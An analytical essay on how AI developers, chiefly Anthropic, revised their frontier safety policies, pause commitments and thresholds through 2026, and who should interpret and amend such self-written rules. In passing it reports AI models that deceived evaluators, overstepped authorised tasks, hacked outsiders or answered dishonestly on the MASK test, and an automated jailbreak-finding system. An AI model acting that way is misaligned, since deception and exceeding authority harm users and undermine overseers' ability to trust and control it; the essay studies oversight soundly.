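Karnofsky argues that Anthropic gave up less than it seemed to. The company could always revise its policy, and every version had let it relax its safeguards under some conditions. METR's 2023 proposal recommended such flexibility. It would let a developer keep building more powerful models if other developers posed unacceptable risks and the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing them, but it would require the developer to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky says a substantial voluntary pause was never among his main goals for these policies.

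But he accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the ship's mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

According to the first commenter on Karnofsky's post, Anthropic employees spread that impression by saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. When the commenter complained that Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, employees replied that the policy was an explicit commitment to which outsiders should hold the company. Some also said that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. This is one person's recollection, but Anthropic's October 2024 changelog supports it, since the company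 wrote there of maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

The commenter had also predicted that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them, and says nearly every employee who heard the prediction dismissed it. At least one outsider therefore expected the outcome that Anthropic now presents partly as a lesson.

Both sides are partly right. Anyone who read the whole policy would have known that the promise could be revoked. But under the 2024 clause, Anthropic could cite a rival's conduct to relax its safeguards only if it publicly acknowledged the risk. By rewriting the policy early, it avoided both the pause and that acknowledgement. The new Risk Reports partly restore this requirement, since Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just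 as dangerous.

Karnofsky considered keeping the old text until Anthropic had to invoke the exception. He thought this would cause little public alarm and would teach other developers that they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient, so he preferred to revise it in advance, on principle. His point about timing is reasonable, and a company that is learning should give advance notice. But other developers could draw the same lesson from an early withdrawal, and GovAI worried that they would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

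### What the critics think was lost

Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on when making important decisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he concluded that the company now had "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models, even if it kept every promise in the new text. Many of the policy's standards require a strong argument that a model is safe, and Anthropic decides which arguments are strong. He could accept that nobody knows all the red lines in advance, but thought it was a bad sign if a company could not name any. He still saw some value in the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the requirement that senior people approve large advances.

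His point about reliance is the same one Kydland and Prescott made about governments. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2024 because it had promised to pause cannot get those years back, while Anthropic has benefited from the promise without having to pause. People will therefore have less reason to rely on its next promises. Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself, but that standard does not account for those who had already acted on the old text.

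The GovAI authors at first reacted rather negatively, mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning, and doubted that a Risk Report admitting high risk while defending a release would get the same reaction as a pause.

They became more positive after a closer look. As they saw it, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the exception, or drop it openly and add other measures. The second option would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred the third because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment nobody would follow. The removal also troubled them less than it did others because they had never thought Anthropic was likely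 to pause.

This last point is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's account. If everyone had expected Anthropic to ignore its promise, the promise would have put little pressure on its risk assessments. The pressure he felt suggests that staff expected breaking it to have bad consequences. He also credits the policy with getting busy teams across the company to build strong filters against biological misuse, although he thinks the main reason was a publicly declared goal and the threat of a pause mattered less. The old promise seems to have had some effect on what Anthropic did, even if nobody could be sure the company would keep it.

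GovAI's list of options is also too short. Anthropic's evidence counts mainly against a pause of several years, so it supports shrinking the commitment much more strongly than removing it. The company could have replaced the open-ended promise with a limited one, such as holding back a model for three months while outsiders examined it. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could have promised minimum spending on its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

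### Learning about one's own restraint

Version 3.0 fits Argyris's description of double-loop learning, and on Hall's scale it is a change of goals. Anthropic had aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what others did. It now puts the industry's overall risk first, and treats its own restraint as useful only so far as it reduces that risk.

The theories are less useful for the particular assumption that Anthropic revised, that a company could hold itself back, because what a company's leaders believe about it affects whether it is true. An engineer's beliefs don't change how much load a beam can carry, but leaders who come to believe that no company will pause are less likely to pause themselves. Karnofsky wrote that he does not believe any frontier AI company would significantly slow down because of such a policy. He was probably well informed, but he was also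 helping to decide what one of those companies would do.

The word "feasible" can hide this difference. Level 5 security may be technically out of reach for now, however willing a company is to achieve it. Pausing is technically easy, and the objection is that the consequences would be bad. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Experience can show that something is impossible, but judging it undesirable depends on values and forecasts, including, in this case, the premise that the world is safer with Anthropic at the front. That premise also favours Anthropic's business, so by Stirling's standard the company should examine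 how its own position affects its confidence in the premise. Karnofsky examined the pressure to understate risks much more closely than the pressure to believe in the value of staying ahead.

The promise was also meant for this situation. People make binding rules because they expect to have persuasive reasons to break them later. Such a reason is therefore weaker evidence than usual that the rule was mistaken, especially if whoever made the rule already knew the reason at the time.

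Voß and colleagues wanted the forum to match the problem. By that standard, a company that has really learned it can't control a danger alone should try to hand some of the decisions to a body that can. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommended that third parties decide which developers must prove their systems are safe and whether they have done so. In June 2026 it called for a way to slow or pause development across the industry, while warning that slowing down alone could backfire, as The Irish Times reported in *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). These steps are consistent with institutional learning, though advocating a rule is much easier than obeying one.

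Anthropic learned that thresholds were hard to measure and that a trigger with serious consequences for the company distorted its own assessments. Its reasons for not pausing alone were mostly available in 2023. The rewrite seems to reflect both real lessons about measurement and a change of mind about accepting the disadvantages of pausing, which the company had always expected.

### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

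Anthropic had revised the new policy four times by July 2026. Besides rewording the automated research threshold, it added in April that it remained free to pause in circumstances the policy does not cover. Anthropic now writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. It could already pause before these additions, and they do not require it to.

Version 3.2, also released in April, clearly tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust some power over how Anthropic is reviewed. Anthropic previously only had to consult the trust about outside reviewers. The trust must now approve them, and it can demand a review of a Risk Report even when the policy does not require one.

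The May revision, version 3.3, redefined the threshold for novel weapons, and the change is hard to call stricter or looser. The old threshold covered significant help towards damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The new one includes damage comparable to COVID-19, but a model meets it only if it can replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic said the change tracked the threat better but did not name a finding behind it.

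Version 3.4 revised the automated research threshold again in July. A model now meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automated research, and the doubling seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling still means fitting two years of progress into one, so a normal ninefold yearly gain would become 81-fold.

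The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much. If a chip shortage would have halved the old rate of progress, for instance, and AI researchers brought it back to normal, AI would have doubled the pace without meeting the threshold. Anthropic explains that such a trend might continue without speeding up, whereas it wants to catch the point at which AI starts to improve itself ever faster. It also admits that this point has "proven difficult to operationalize". The explanation is specific enough for readers to dispute, which is more than Anthropic offered for many earlier changes, but the change still narrows the threshold.

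The same revision requires Anthropic to show a completely unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material as reasons for the change. In return, it must disclose whenever it removes material from the public version.

Meanwhile, the Roadmap was producing its first results. The table shows the targets in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) alongside the outcomes that Anthropic (2026) recorded in the Roadmap's list of updates.

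| Goal set in February 2026 | Target date | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two started; Anthropic postponed one later deadline from May to September and did little of the planned work on physical security |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished in March; no follow-up goal |
| Find jailbreaks better than bug-bounty participants do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
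| Check systematically that Claude follows its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |

The design worked well for the jailbreak goal. Anthropic compared an automated attacker with the people who had earned its bounties, using eight questions on each of three generations of filters. The automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had published the standard eight months earlier.

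Anthropic's handling of its alignment goal is less reassuring. It retired the goal 18 days after the target date and did not replace it with another alignment goal. It had sampled its training data for conflicts with Claude's principles, and stopped doing this routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That is a specific finding, although a check that has found nothing so far may still be worth keeping. Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended, but cited no finding to explain why. Missing a Roadmap goal led to a paragraph on a web page, whereas a missing safeguard could in principle have stopped a launch under the old policy.

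Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Version 3.4 of its policy, which was still current on 2 December, allowed such a pause but no longer required one outside the situations in its appendix on competitors.

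## Conduct when keeping the rule is costly

When Anthropic paused general releases in November 2026, it gave up sales, which is better evidence of a company's intentions than anything it writes. But its policy did not require the pause. A developer that holds back at its own expense is following a rule if going ahead would have broken its published policy, and showing discretionary restraint if the policy left the choice to its judgement. Both can protect people equally well at the time, but they give outsiders different grounds for predicting what the developer will do next.

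| Case | Rule then in force | What the developer did | Cost | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Version 1: tests and limits on release, with no clear duty to publish a report on each model | Released the model without a safety report | None | Publishing a report was customary |
| Anthropic, ASL-3, May 2025 | Version 2.2: ASL-3 safeguards unless a model is clearly below the weapons threshold | Released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards | Months of preparation, but no known delay | Yes |
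| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Version 3.1: no threshold for cyberattacks | Gave the model only to selected organisations | About two months of general sales | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Version 2: adequate safeguards for High and Critical models | Shelved the model | A launch planned for October | Unclear |
| Anthropic, automated research threshold, November 2026 | Version 3.4: safety goals, reports and sometimes outside review | Declared the threshold met in a share prospectus | Unclear | Partly |
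| Anthropic, delays announced on 30 November 2026 | Version 3.4: no general duty to delay | Held back releases, internal use of one model and training of the next | At least six weeks for training | Apparently not |

### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and no report for GPT-4.1

Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 is the clearest case of a developer following a rule despite the burden. The company could not show that Claude Opus 4 was safely below the weapons threshold, so releasing it under ASL-2 would have broken the policy. The evidence was ambiguous enough that Anthropic could have declared the model safe, and probably nobody outside the company could have proved it wrong. A company that kept its policy only for show would have been tempted to make that claim.

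The burden was moderate, however, and Anthropic later judged it reasonable. The company still cites its ASL-3 work as an example of a public goal that got many departments to cooperate, but the launch went ahead, and the company had narrowed the security standard eight days earlier. A pause of several years would have been a much harder test, and Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment before facing it.

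A month earlier, on 14 April 2025, OpenAI had taken the easier course and released GPT-4.1, a model for software developers, without a system card, the safety report it usually published with a major model. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a system card. On 15 April, OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework.

The omission probably broke no rule in version 1, and the explanation was plausible because OpenAI already had stronger models. But OpenAI decided for itself what counted as a frontier model, and a short report would have taken little work. The case is weak evidence about how OpenAI would treat a rule that was hard to keep. It does show that some of the openness outsiders had come to expect was only customary, so OpenAI could stop providing it without amending any rule.

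### Restraint beyond the written rule

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The organisations used it to secure their own software. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which had taken effect at the start of that month, set thresholds for weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, so hacking ability alone did not trigger any of them. Anthropic first offered a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

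Outside evidence partly supports Anthropic's reason. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Customers would also have paid for the model's hacking skill, which makes the restriction more significant. Its cost is harder to establish. For instance, a company short of computing power would lose less by limiting a model to a few customers, because it could not have served everyone.

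OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. Reuters reported it on 28 September 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, deception alone can't block a release, but a model that oversteps its authority might make the required safeguards inadequate. Because OpenAI hasn't published pass marks, outsiders can't tell whether the framework required the decision or OpenAI applied a stricter internal standard.

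OpenAI probably gave up less revenue by holding the model back than it appears. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so the company had ordinary business reasons to withhold it, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, which was dangerous but also an excellent product, is stronger evidence that a company will give up revenue for safety.

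### A threshold met during a share offering

Anthropic declared its automated research threshold met while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its work until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. On 9 November, in the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the redefined threshold counts both observed and expected progress.

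Anthropic had earlier judged, in its August Risk Report, that the acceleration was below the factor of 2 needed to meet the threshold. METR, which saw a private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures and thought the public version understated it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes, however, that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned the other way.

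METR's wider investigation lasted about eleven weeks and drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

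Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic gained little from an estimate just below the threshold, since the main immediate consequence of crossing it would have been an outside review, which METR carried out anyway. Under version 2.2, crossing the threshold could have led to a pause, so Anthropic would have had a much stronger reason to settle on 1.97.

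It is also hard to tell how much, if at all, the November declaration hurt Anthropic. US securities law requires companies selling shares to disclose material risks, so leaving it out might have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits. Some investors may even have welcomed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan was using AI to improve AI, and a doubled pace of progress would have been good news to investors who believed in that plan.

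Few duties followed. Version 3.4 did not yet require Anthropic to get outside review, because Anthropic had not named a model that had itself crossed the threshold. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had asked whether Anthropic would formally state that a model had crossed one of its next thresholds, and judged that the filing did not settle the question. The duty to delay when Anthropic leads the field was also unlikely to apply, because it requires Anthropic to have clear evidence that no competitor is close, and the leading companies are only months apart.

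In November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". After it declared the threshold met, it mainly faced the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap.

### How the Roadmap goals turned out

Anthropic wrote in the Roadmap that it expected to accomplish most of its goals by the time AI could automate or dramatically speed up research, which it thought might happen as soon as early 2027. The table shows where those goals stood in October 2026, three weeks before Anthropic declared the threshold met.

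| What Anthropic expected to have in place | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ambitious security research projects | Finished on 30 September, after one postponement |
| An internal method of finding jailbreaks that beats outside participants | Finished almost three months early |
| Automated investigation of attacks | Unfinished; due on 1 January 2027 |
| Policy proposals for the whole industry | Finished in July; two new policy goals added |
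| Central records of all critical AI development, checked by AI | Unfinished; due on 1 January 2027 |
| Systematic checks of Claude's alignment | Goal retired; assessments continue without a target |

This is a fairly good record for targets that Anthropic never called hard commitments. In June Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals aimed mainly at the US federal government, and counted it as meeting the policy goal. But some goals were easy. Anthropic had been "highly confident" it would start the security projects and write a report on how long to keep customers' data, so completing them proved little. It had only moderate confidence in the jailbreak goal and in much of the alignment goal. It met the jailbreak goal early, with an automated system that did in a day or two what had taken bounty hunters weeks or months. It retired the alignment goal.

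The security projects offer a small example of learning. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of one project so that the same staff could work on more immediate security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks, which have no ordinary connection to the outside world, would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". The experiment had apparently persuaded the company to favour a stricter safeguard.

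Anthropic revised the alignment goal before retiring it. Under the original text, the company had 90 days after "relevant internal updates" to publish changes to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In July, it changed the start of the 90 days to the internal or external deployment of a model trained on the updated constitution. Anthropic called this a clarification, although the 90 days now start later. The change was reasonable, since a draft that is never used to train a deployed model may not need publishing. The public log showed the old and new wording side by side, and few of the framework revisions were documented as clearly.

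The retirement of the Roadmap goal matters more because version 3.4 of the policy still lists systematic alignment assessments among Anthropic's plans for the automated research threshold. According to a footnote, this list only summarises commitments made elsewhere, so it is unclear how much of that plan still binds Anthropic. GovAI reports that Anthropic says falling short of its goals would "reflect poorly" on the company, and no heavier penalty seems to apply.

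Anthropic also wrote that it would try to avoid making goals less ambitious just because it couldn't achieve them. It said it was retiring the alignment goal to reflect on which goals work best. Its testing had fallen short of the plan, so outsiders can't be sure that difficulty didn't influence the decision.

### The delays announced on 30 November

In September, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for a slower pace so that risk prevention would have time to keep up with AI capabilities. On 30 November, he listed steps that Anthropic had taken by itself, including three delays, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

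Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. It also limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, and delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the pretraining delay would last at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applied the six weeks to the release instead. The passages Johnson quotes about the release give no length, so Lotz's account is probably right and the release pause has no fixed end.

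On the public evidence, Anthropic could have released the new models without breaking its policy. Version 3.4 requires the company to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as its original ones, so the release pause would have been compulsory if the new models had weakened the filters below that level. But Amodei called the company's actions voluntary and unilateral, and referred to the standard "we believe more capable models require".

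Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up nearly half the lead. If Anthropic is really improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, it now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it did then in twelve. But these figures are upper limits on what Anthropic gave up. Researchers can keep improving data and methods while they wait, and outsiders have never seen the schedule against which Anthropic measured the delay.

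The training delay resembles what the old pause commitment would have required. Anthropic disclosed that it was holding back training, mainly to secure its model weights, within three weeks of declaring that it had met the research threshold. But Anthropic now chooses how secure the weights must be and how long to wait. Amodei said the company could delay further if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Under the old commitment, it would have had to wait until it met the standard or publicly invoked an exception.

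Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models. If Anthropic trained four such models a year, the waits would total 56 days, though work with older models could continue during them. He presents this as a small first step towards limiting AI's ability to improve itself.

The November delays count against two predictions. After version 3.0, Mowshowitz reported that many close observers expected Anthropic to make some effort, but not to do anything that would interfere much with its business plans. In October, he took the share prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone. Taken at face value, the delays did interfere with its plans, and the company adopted them without waiting for rivals. However, Johnson thought Amodei had also suggested that Anthropic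 would not stand by while competitors passed it, and saw the pause as a way to push them to support a wider halt.

### Calvin and Amodei on Anthropic's record

The same question had set off a public argument in October. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed nine things he thought fit poorly with Anthropic's image as the careful company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the list and Amodei's reply.

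Some of Calvin's items concerned Anthropic's speed and size, such as deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research. Others concerned its politics, including a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. He also cited a letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders.

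Calvin's strongest point was that the new rules were weakest on internal deployment, where the danger might appear earliest. Anthropic had given up its pause commitment, and according to Calvin, its Frontier Compliance Framework contained no binding provisions on internal deployment. A company that automates its research will use its most powerful models internally first.

Amodei answered that Anthropic's sacrifices over the past year far outweighed Calvin's list. He said the company had supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular and supporting it was politically risky. It had applied very strong biological filters after seeing worrying results in trials and blocking possible attempts to misuse its models for weapons. It had also delayed Mythos and refused to sell to companies based in China. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the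 draft bill better, but defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility.

The best part of this reply is the range of sacrifices, because a series of choices that angered politicians and turned away customers is harder to explain as publicity than a single one. Mowshowitz agreed that the sacrifices were substantial, though he suspected that other considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several cases. He kept this mixed view after the November essay, writing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

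Amodei had the stronger case on what Anthropic was willing to do, and Calvin on binding rules. Anthropic's policy required the biological filters and some of the published risk reports that Amodei mentioned, but not its support for SB 53, the delay of Mythos or the refusal to sell to Chinese companies. His list therefore leaves Calvin's point largely unanswered, and an appeal to flexibility is too general to answer it. Several of Calvin's other items are weak evidence on binding rules, because buying computing power and spending heavily on research broke no safety commitment, however much they added to the race.

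### What a costly delay can prove

Costly restraint is good evidence that a company's concern for safety is not just for show, but much weaker evidence that a written rule controls what the company does. Anthropic was stricter with Mythos Preview than its policy required. That is reassuring, but its conduct still differed from the policy's text, and someone who had read only the policy would have predicted the wrong outcome.

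A simple model shows what each kind of case can reveal. Let V be the longest delay that a company's leaders would accept for the sake of safety if no rule applied. Let P be the extra delay they would accept to avoid breaking a published rule. The company will accept a delay of length C if

C ≤ V + P.

Suppose the leaders would accept a delay of up to 8 weeks without a rule (V) and up to 20 weeks with one (P). They would accept a 6-week delay either way, a 20-week delay only with the rule, and a 30-week delay in neither case. An outsider who sees a voluntary 6-week delay learns that V is at least 6, but nothing about P. The outsider learns about P only from a required delay that lasts longer than the leaders would have accepted without the rule.

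None of these cases clearly passes that harder test. Anthropic might have applied strong biological filters in 2025 without a rule, although Karnofsky's account suggests that the policy helped teams finish them. V can also change quickly. A new chief executive, weaker finances or a rival's breakthrough could reduce it, and Anthropic now has public shareholders who may object to long delays. A binding rule is meant to protect the public if V falls.

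The known cases are also a biased sample. Developers have good reason to publicise a launch they delayed and little reason to publicise one they approved after a doubtful judgement, which from outside looks like any other launch. The sample can also miss good conduct, because a company that cancels a dangerous project may keep it secret. Anthropic supplies most of the cases here partly because it publishes more, so a developer with no known cases may have behaved better or worse. To estimate how often developers keep costly rules, someone would have to count every time a rule became costly, including the times that never became public.

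Outside evaluators working inside companies could begin that count. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what Amodei calls "employee-like access". In its review of the August report, METR accepted Anthropic's right to remove non-public information but kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed any and whether any findings depended on it. An evaluator on similar terms could record when a safety standard first put a launch at risk, how the rule was worded that day, and whether the company changed the rule or the launch. An early opportunity will come in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether its progress on safety and security justifies ending the delay.

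## What the disputes show about rules written by those they bind

In January, Anthropic will judge its progress against a standard that it wrote and can change. A developer can write its framework's rules, interpret them, judge whether a model has triggered them, and amend them. Whether a revision looks like learning often depends on who holds one of these four separate powers.

### One dispute for each power

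xAI used the power to write in August 2025, when it set its limit of 50% dishonesty on the MASK test. Suppose it had later lowered the limit to 40%. Compared with xAI's own starting point, that would look like a company learning to be stricter. If an outside body had started the limit at 5%, the same 40% would have been a large concession.

OpenAI's dispute was about what its own rule meant. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cyberattacks. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting against its operators. OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Mowshowitz and Adler thought the wording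 was clear. Rewording the rule would correct a drafting error, which is a form of learning, if OpenAI is right, but would excuse a breach if its critics are. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question before the launch.

The dispute at Google was over whether a model had met the trigger for new evaluations, which the company promises when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, the watchdog Gallagher writes for, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further tests and found the model safe.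 A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that Deep Think had been running on a new model. Whoever judges whether a trigger has been met also decides whether the company has to collect evidence that it or others might learn from.

xAI supplies the example for amendment too. It deleted its limit on dishonesty in June 2026 without naming a finding against it. If it had needed an outside body's consent, it would have had to produce a finding or keep the limit.

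A company can use one of these powers in place of another. A week after xAI published the limit, it released a coding model that was dishonest 71.9% of the time on MASK, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. This argument had the effect of an amendment but left the text unchanged, so comparing versions of the text would not have revealed it. Any check on one power may therefore push a company towards using another.

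### Why wording does not settle the next case

The sociologists Barry Barnes and David Bloor argued that the wording of a rule doesn't determine how it will be applied in future, a view they called finitism. People learn a term from a finite number of examples, and a new case resembles those examples in some ways and differs in others. A definition can't settle which resemblances matter, because people also have to decide how to apply its words. The users of the term decide, and their decision becomes another example for the next case.

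In a thought experiment by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, a teacher trains a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil gets everything right up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. All the examples he has seen fit his rule as well as they fit the teacher's. On Bloor's account, 1,002 is the right answer because a community of people counts that way and corrects those who don't. Rules still constrain people, who usually agree so completely on how to apply them that they never notice they are making a decision. But their agreement comes from training and correction as much as from the words of the rule.

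Many philosophers reject this and think the meaning of "add 2" settles every future case, whatever anyone does. But the argument about safety frameworks needs only the weaker claim that competent readers can disagree about how the wording applies. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase from OpenAI's first framework about which observers could reasonably disagree. British government guidance recommends thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. A numerical threshold makes such agreement easier, but xAI's limit was numerical, and the dispute was over which models it covered.

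The problem is worse for systems that do not exist yet. Everyone has seen thousands of vehicles, but in 2023 nobody had seen an AI system that could automate a research laboratory, so there were no agreed examples to compare a new case with. Even what counts as a single system can change. Google's rule works well if a company trains a model, tests it and releases it, but less well if the company releases a "mode" without saying which model is underneath. The first people to apply such a rule usually work for the company that wrote it, with nobody in a position to correct them. They are deciding what the rule will require while still working out what it means, which is why learning and loosening can be so hard to tell apart, even inside the company.

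Courts and regulators routinely apply open-ended rules. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule banning vehicles from a park, which plainly covers a car but perhaps not a bicycle or a toy car. Judges settle such cases, and they have applied duties like "reasonable care" to machines that no legislator imagined. They can do this because they did not write the rule, are not parties to the dispute, must give reasons, and can be overruled on appeal.

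This objection is largely right, and it places the problem in the lack of an outside judge rather than in vague wording. A loosely worded rule with an independent interpreter may restrain a company more than an exact rule the company interprets alone. Finitism supports this conclusion, since a rule's practical meaning depends on who decides how it applies. But courts mostly rule after the harm and build up a rule's meaning over many cases. A developer may cross a particular threshold only once, so an outside interpreter would have to decide within weeks, before the launch.

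To get more shared examples, Pistillo proposes that standards bodies divide each dangerous ability into the smaller skills a model needs first, and that every company adopt the same list. Companies would still disagree about borderline cases, but each decision would then be a precedent for the others.

### How much of the rule-making should stay with developers

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended a "trust but verify" policy that builds on industry's expertise and adds independent checks of its safety claims. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explains that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but leave people unprotected if they wait. If companies write the rules and disclose their evidence, lawmakers can draw on that evidence. Companies can also change a test within weeks, while a legislature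 might take years.

Companies that write their own rules can also experiment, and there is some evidence of this benefit. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. The companies had evidently come up with different good ideas, but the gap also shows that they had not copied one another's much.

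Thomas Hobbes made the opposing case about sovereigns in *Leviathan* (1651), arguing that whoever can bind can also release, so someone bound only to himself is not bound at all. On this view, a framework that the company can revise without anyone else's consent is a statement of present intentions. Two critics whom Gallagher cites, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that firms resist fixed triggers because these take away discretion that managers may want when competition gets tougher.

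Hobbes's conclusion is too strong for companies. Staff can leave, customers can complain and legislators can respond, so a company faces some penalty for releasing itself from a commitment. The dispute over Anthropic's original pause promise shows that people rely on revocable commitments. But the penalty is uncertain, and a company can reduce it by describing the change vaguely.

The two cases conflict less when the powers to draft, judge triggers, interpret and amend are considered separately. Speed, technical knowledge and experiment are good reasons to let developers draft the rules and propose changes. They are weaker reasons to let developers judge whether a trigger has been met, since outsiders with enough access can acquire much of the same knowledge and don't gain from a launch. They hardly support exclusive control over interpretation, because a company that makes a promise has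 no special insight into what others could reasonably take it to mean. A company needs to tighten a rule quickly after an unpleasant discovery, but it seldom needs to loosen one quickly. Requiring outside approval for every change would bring back the efficacy paradox, but requiring it only for loosening would leave the company free to add protections.

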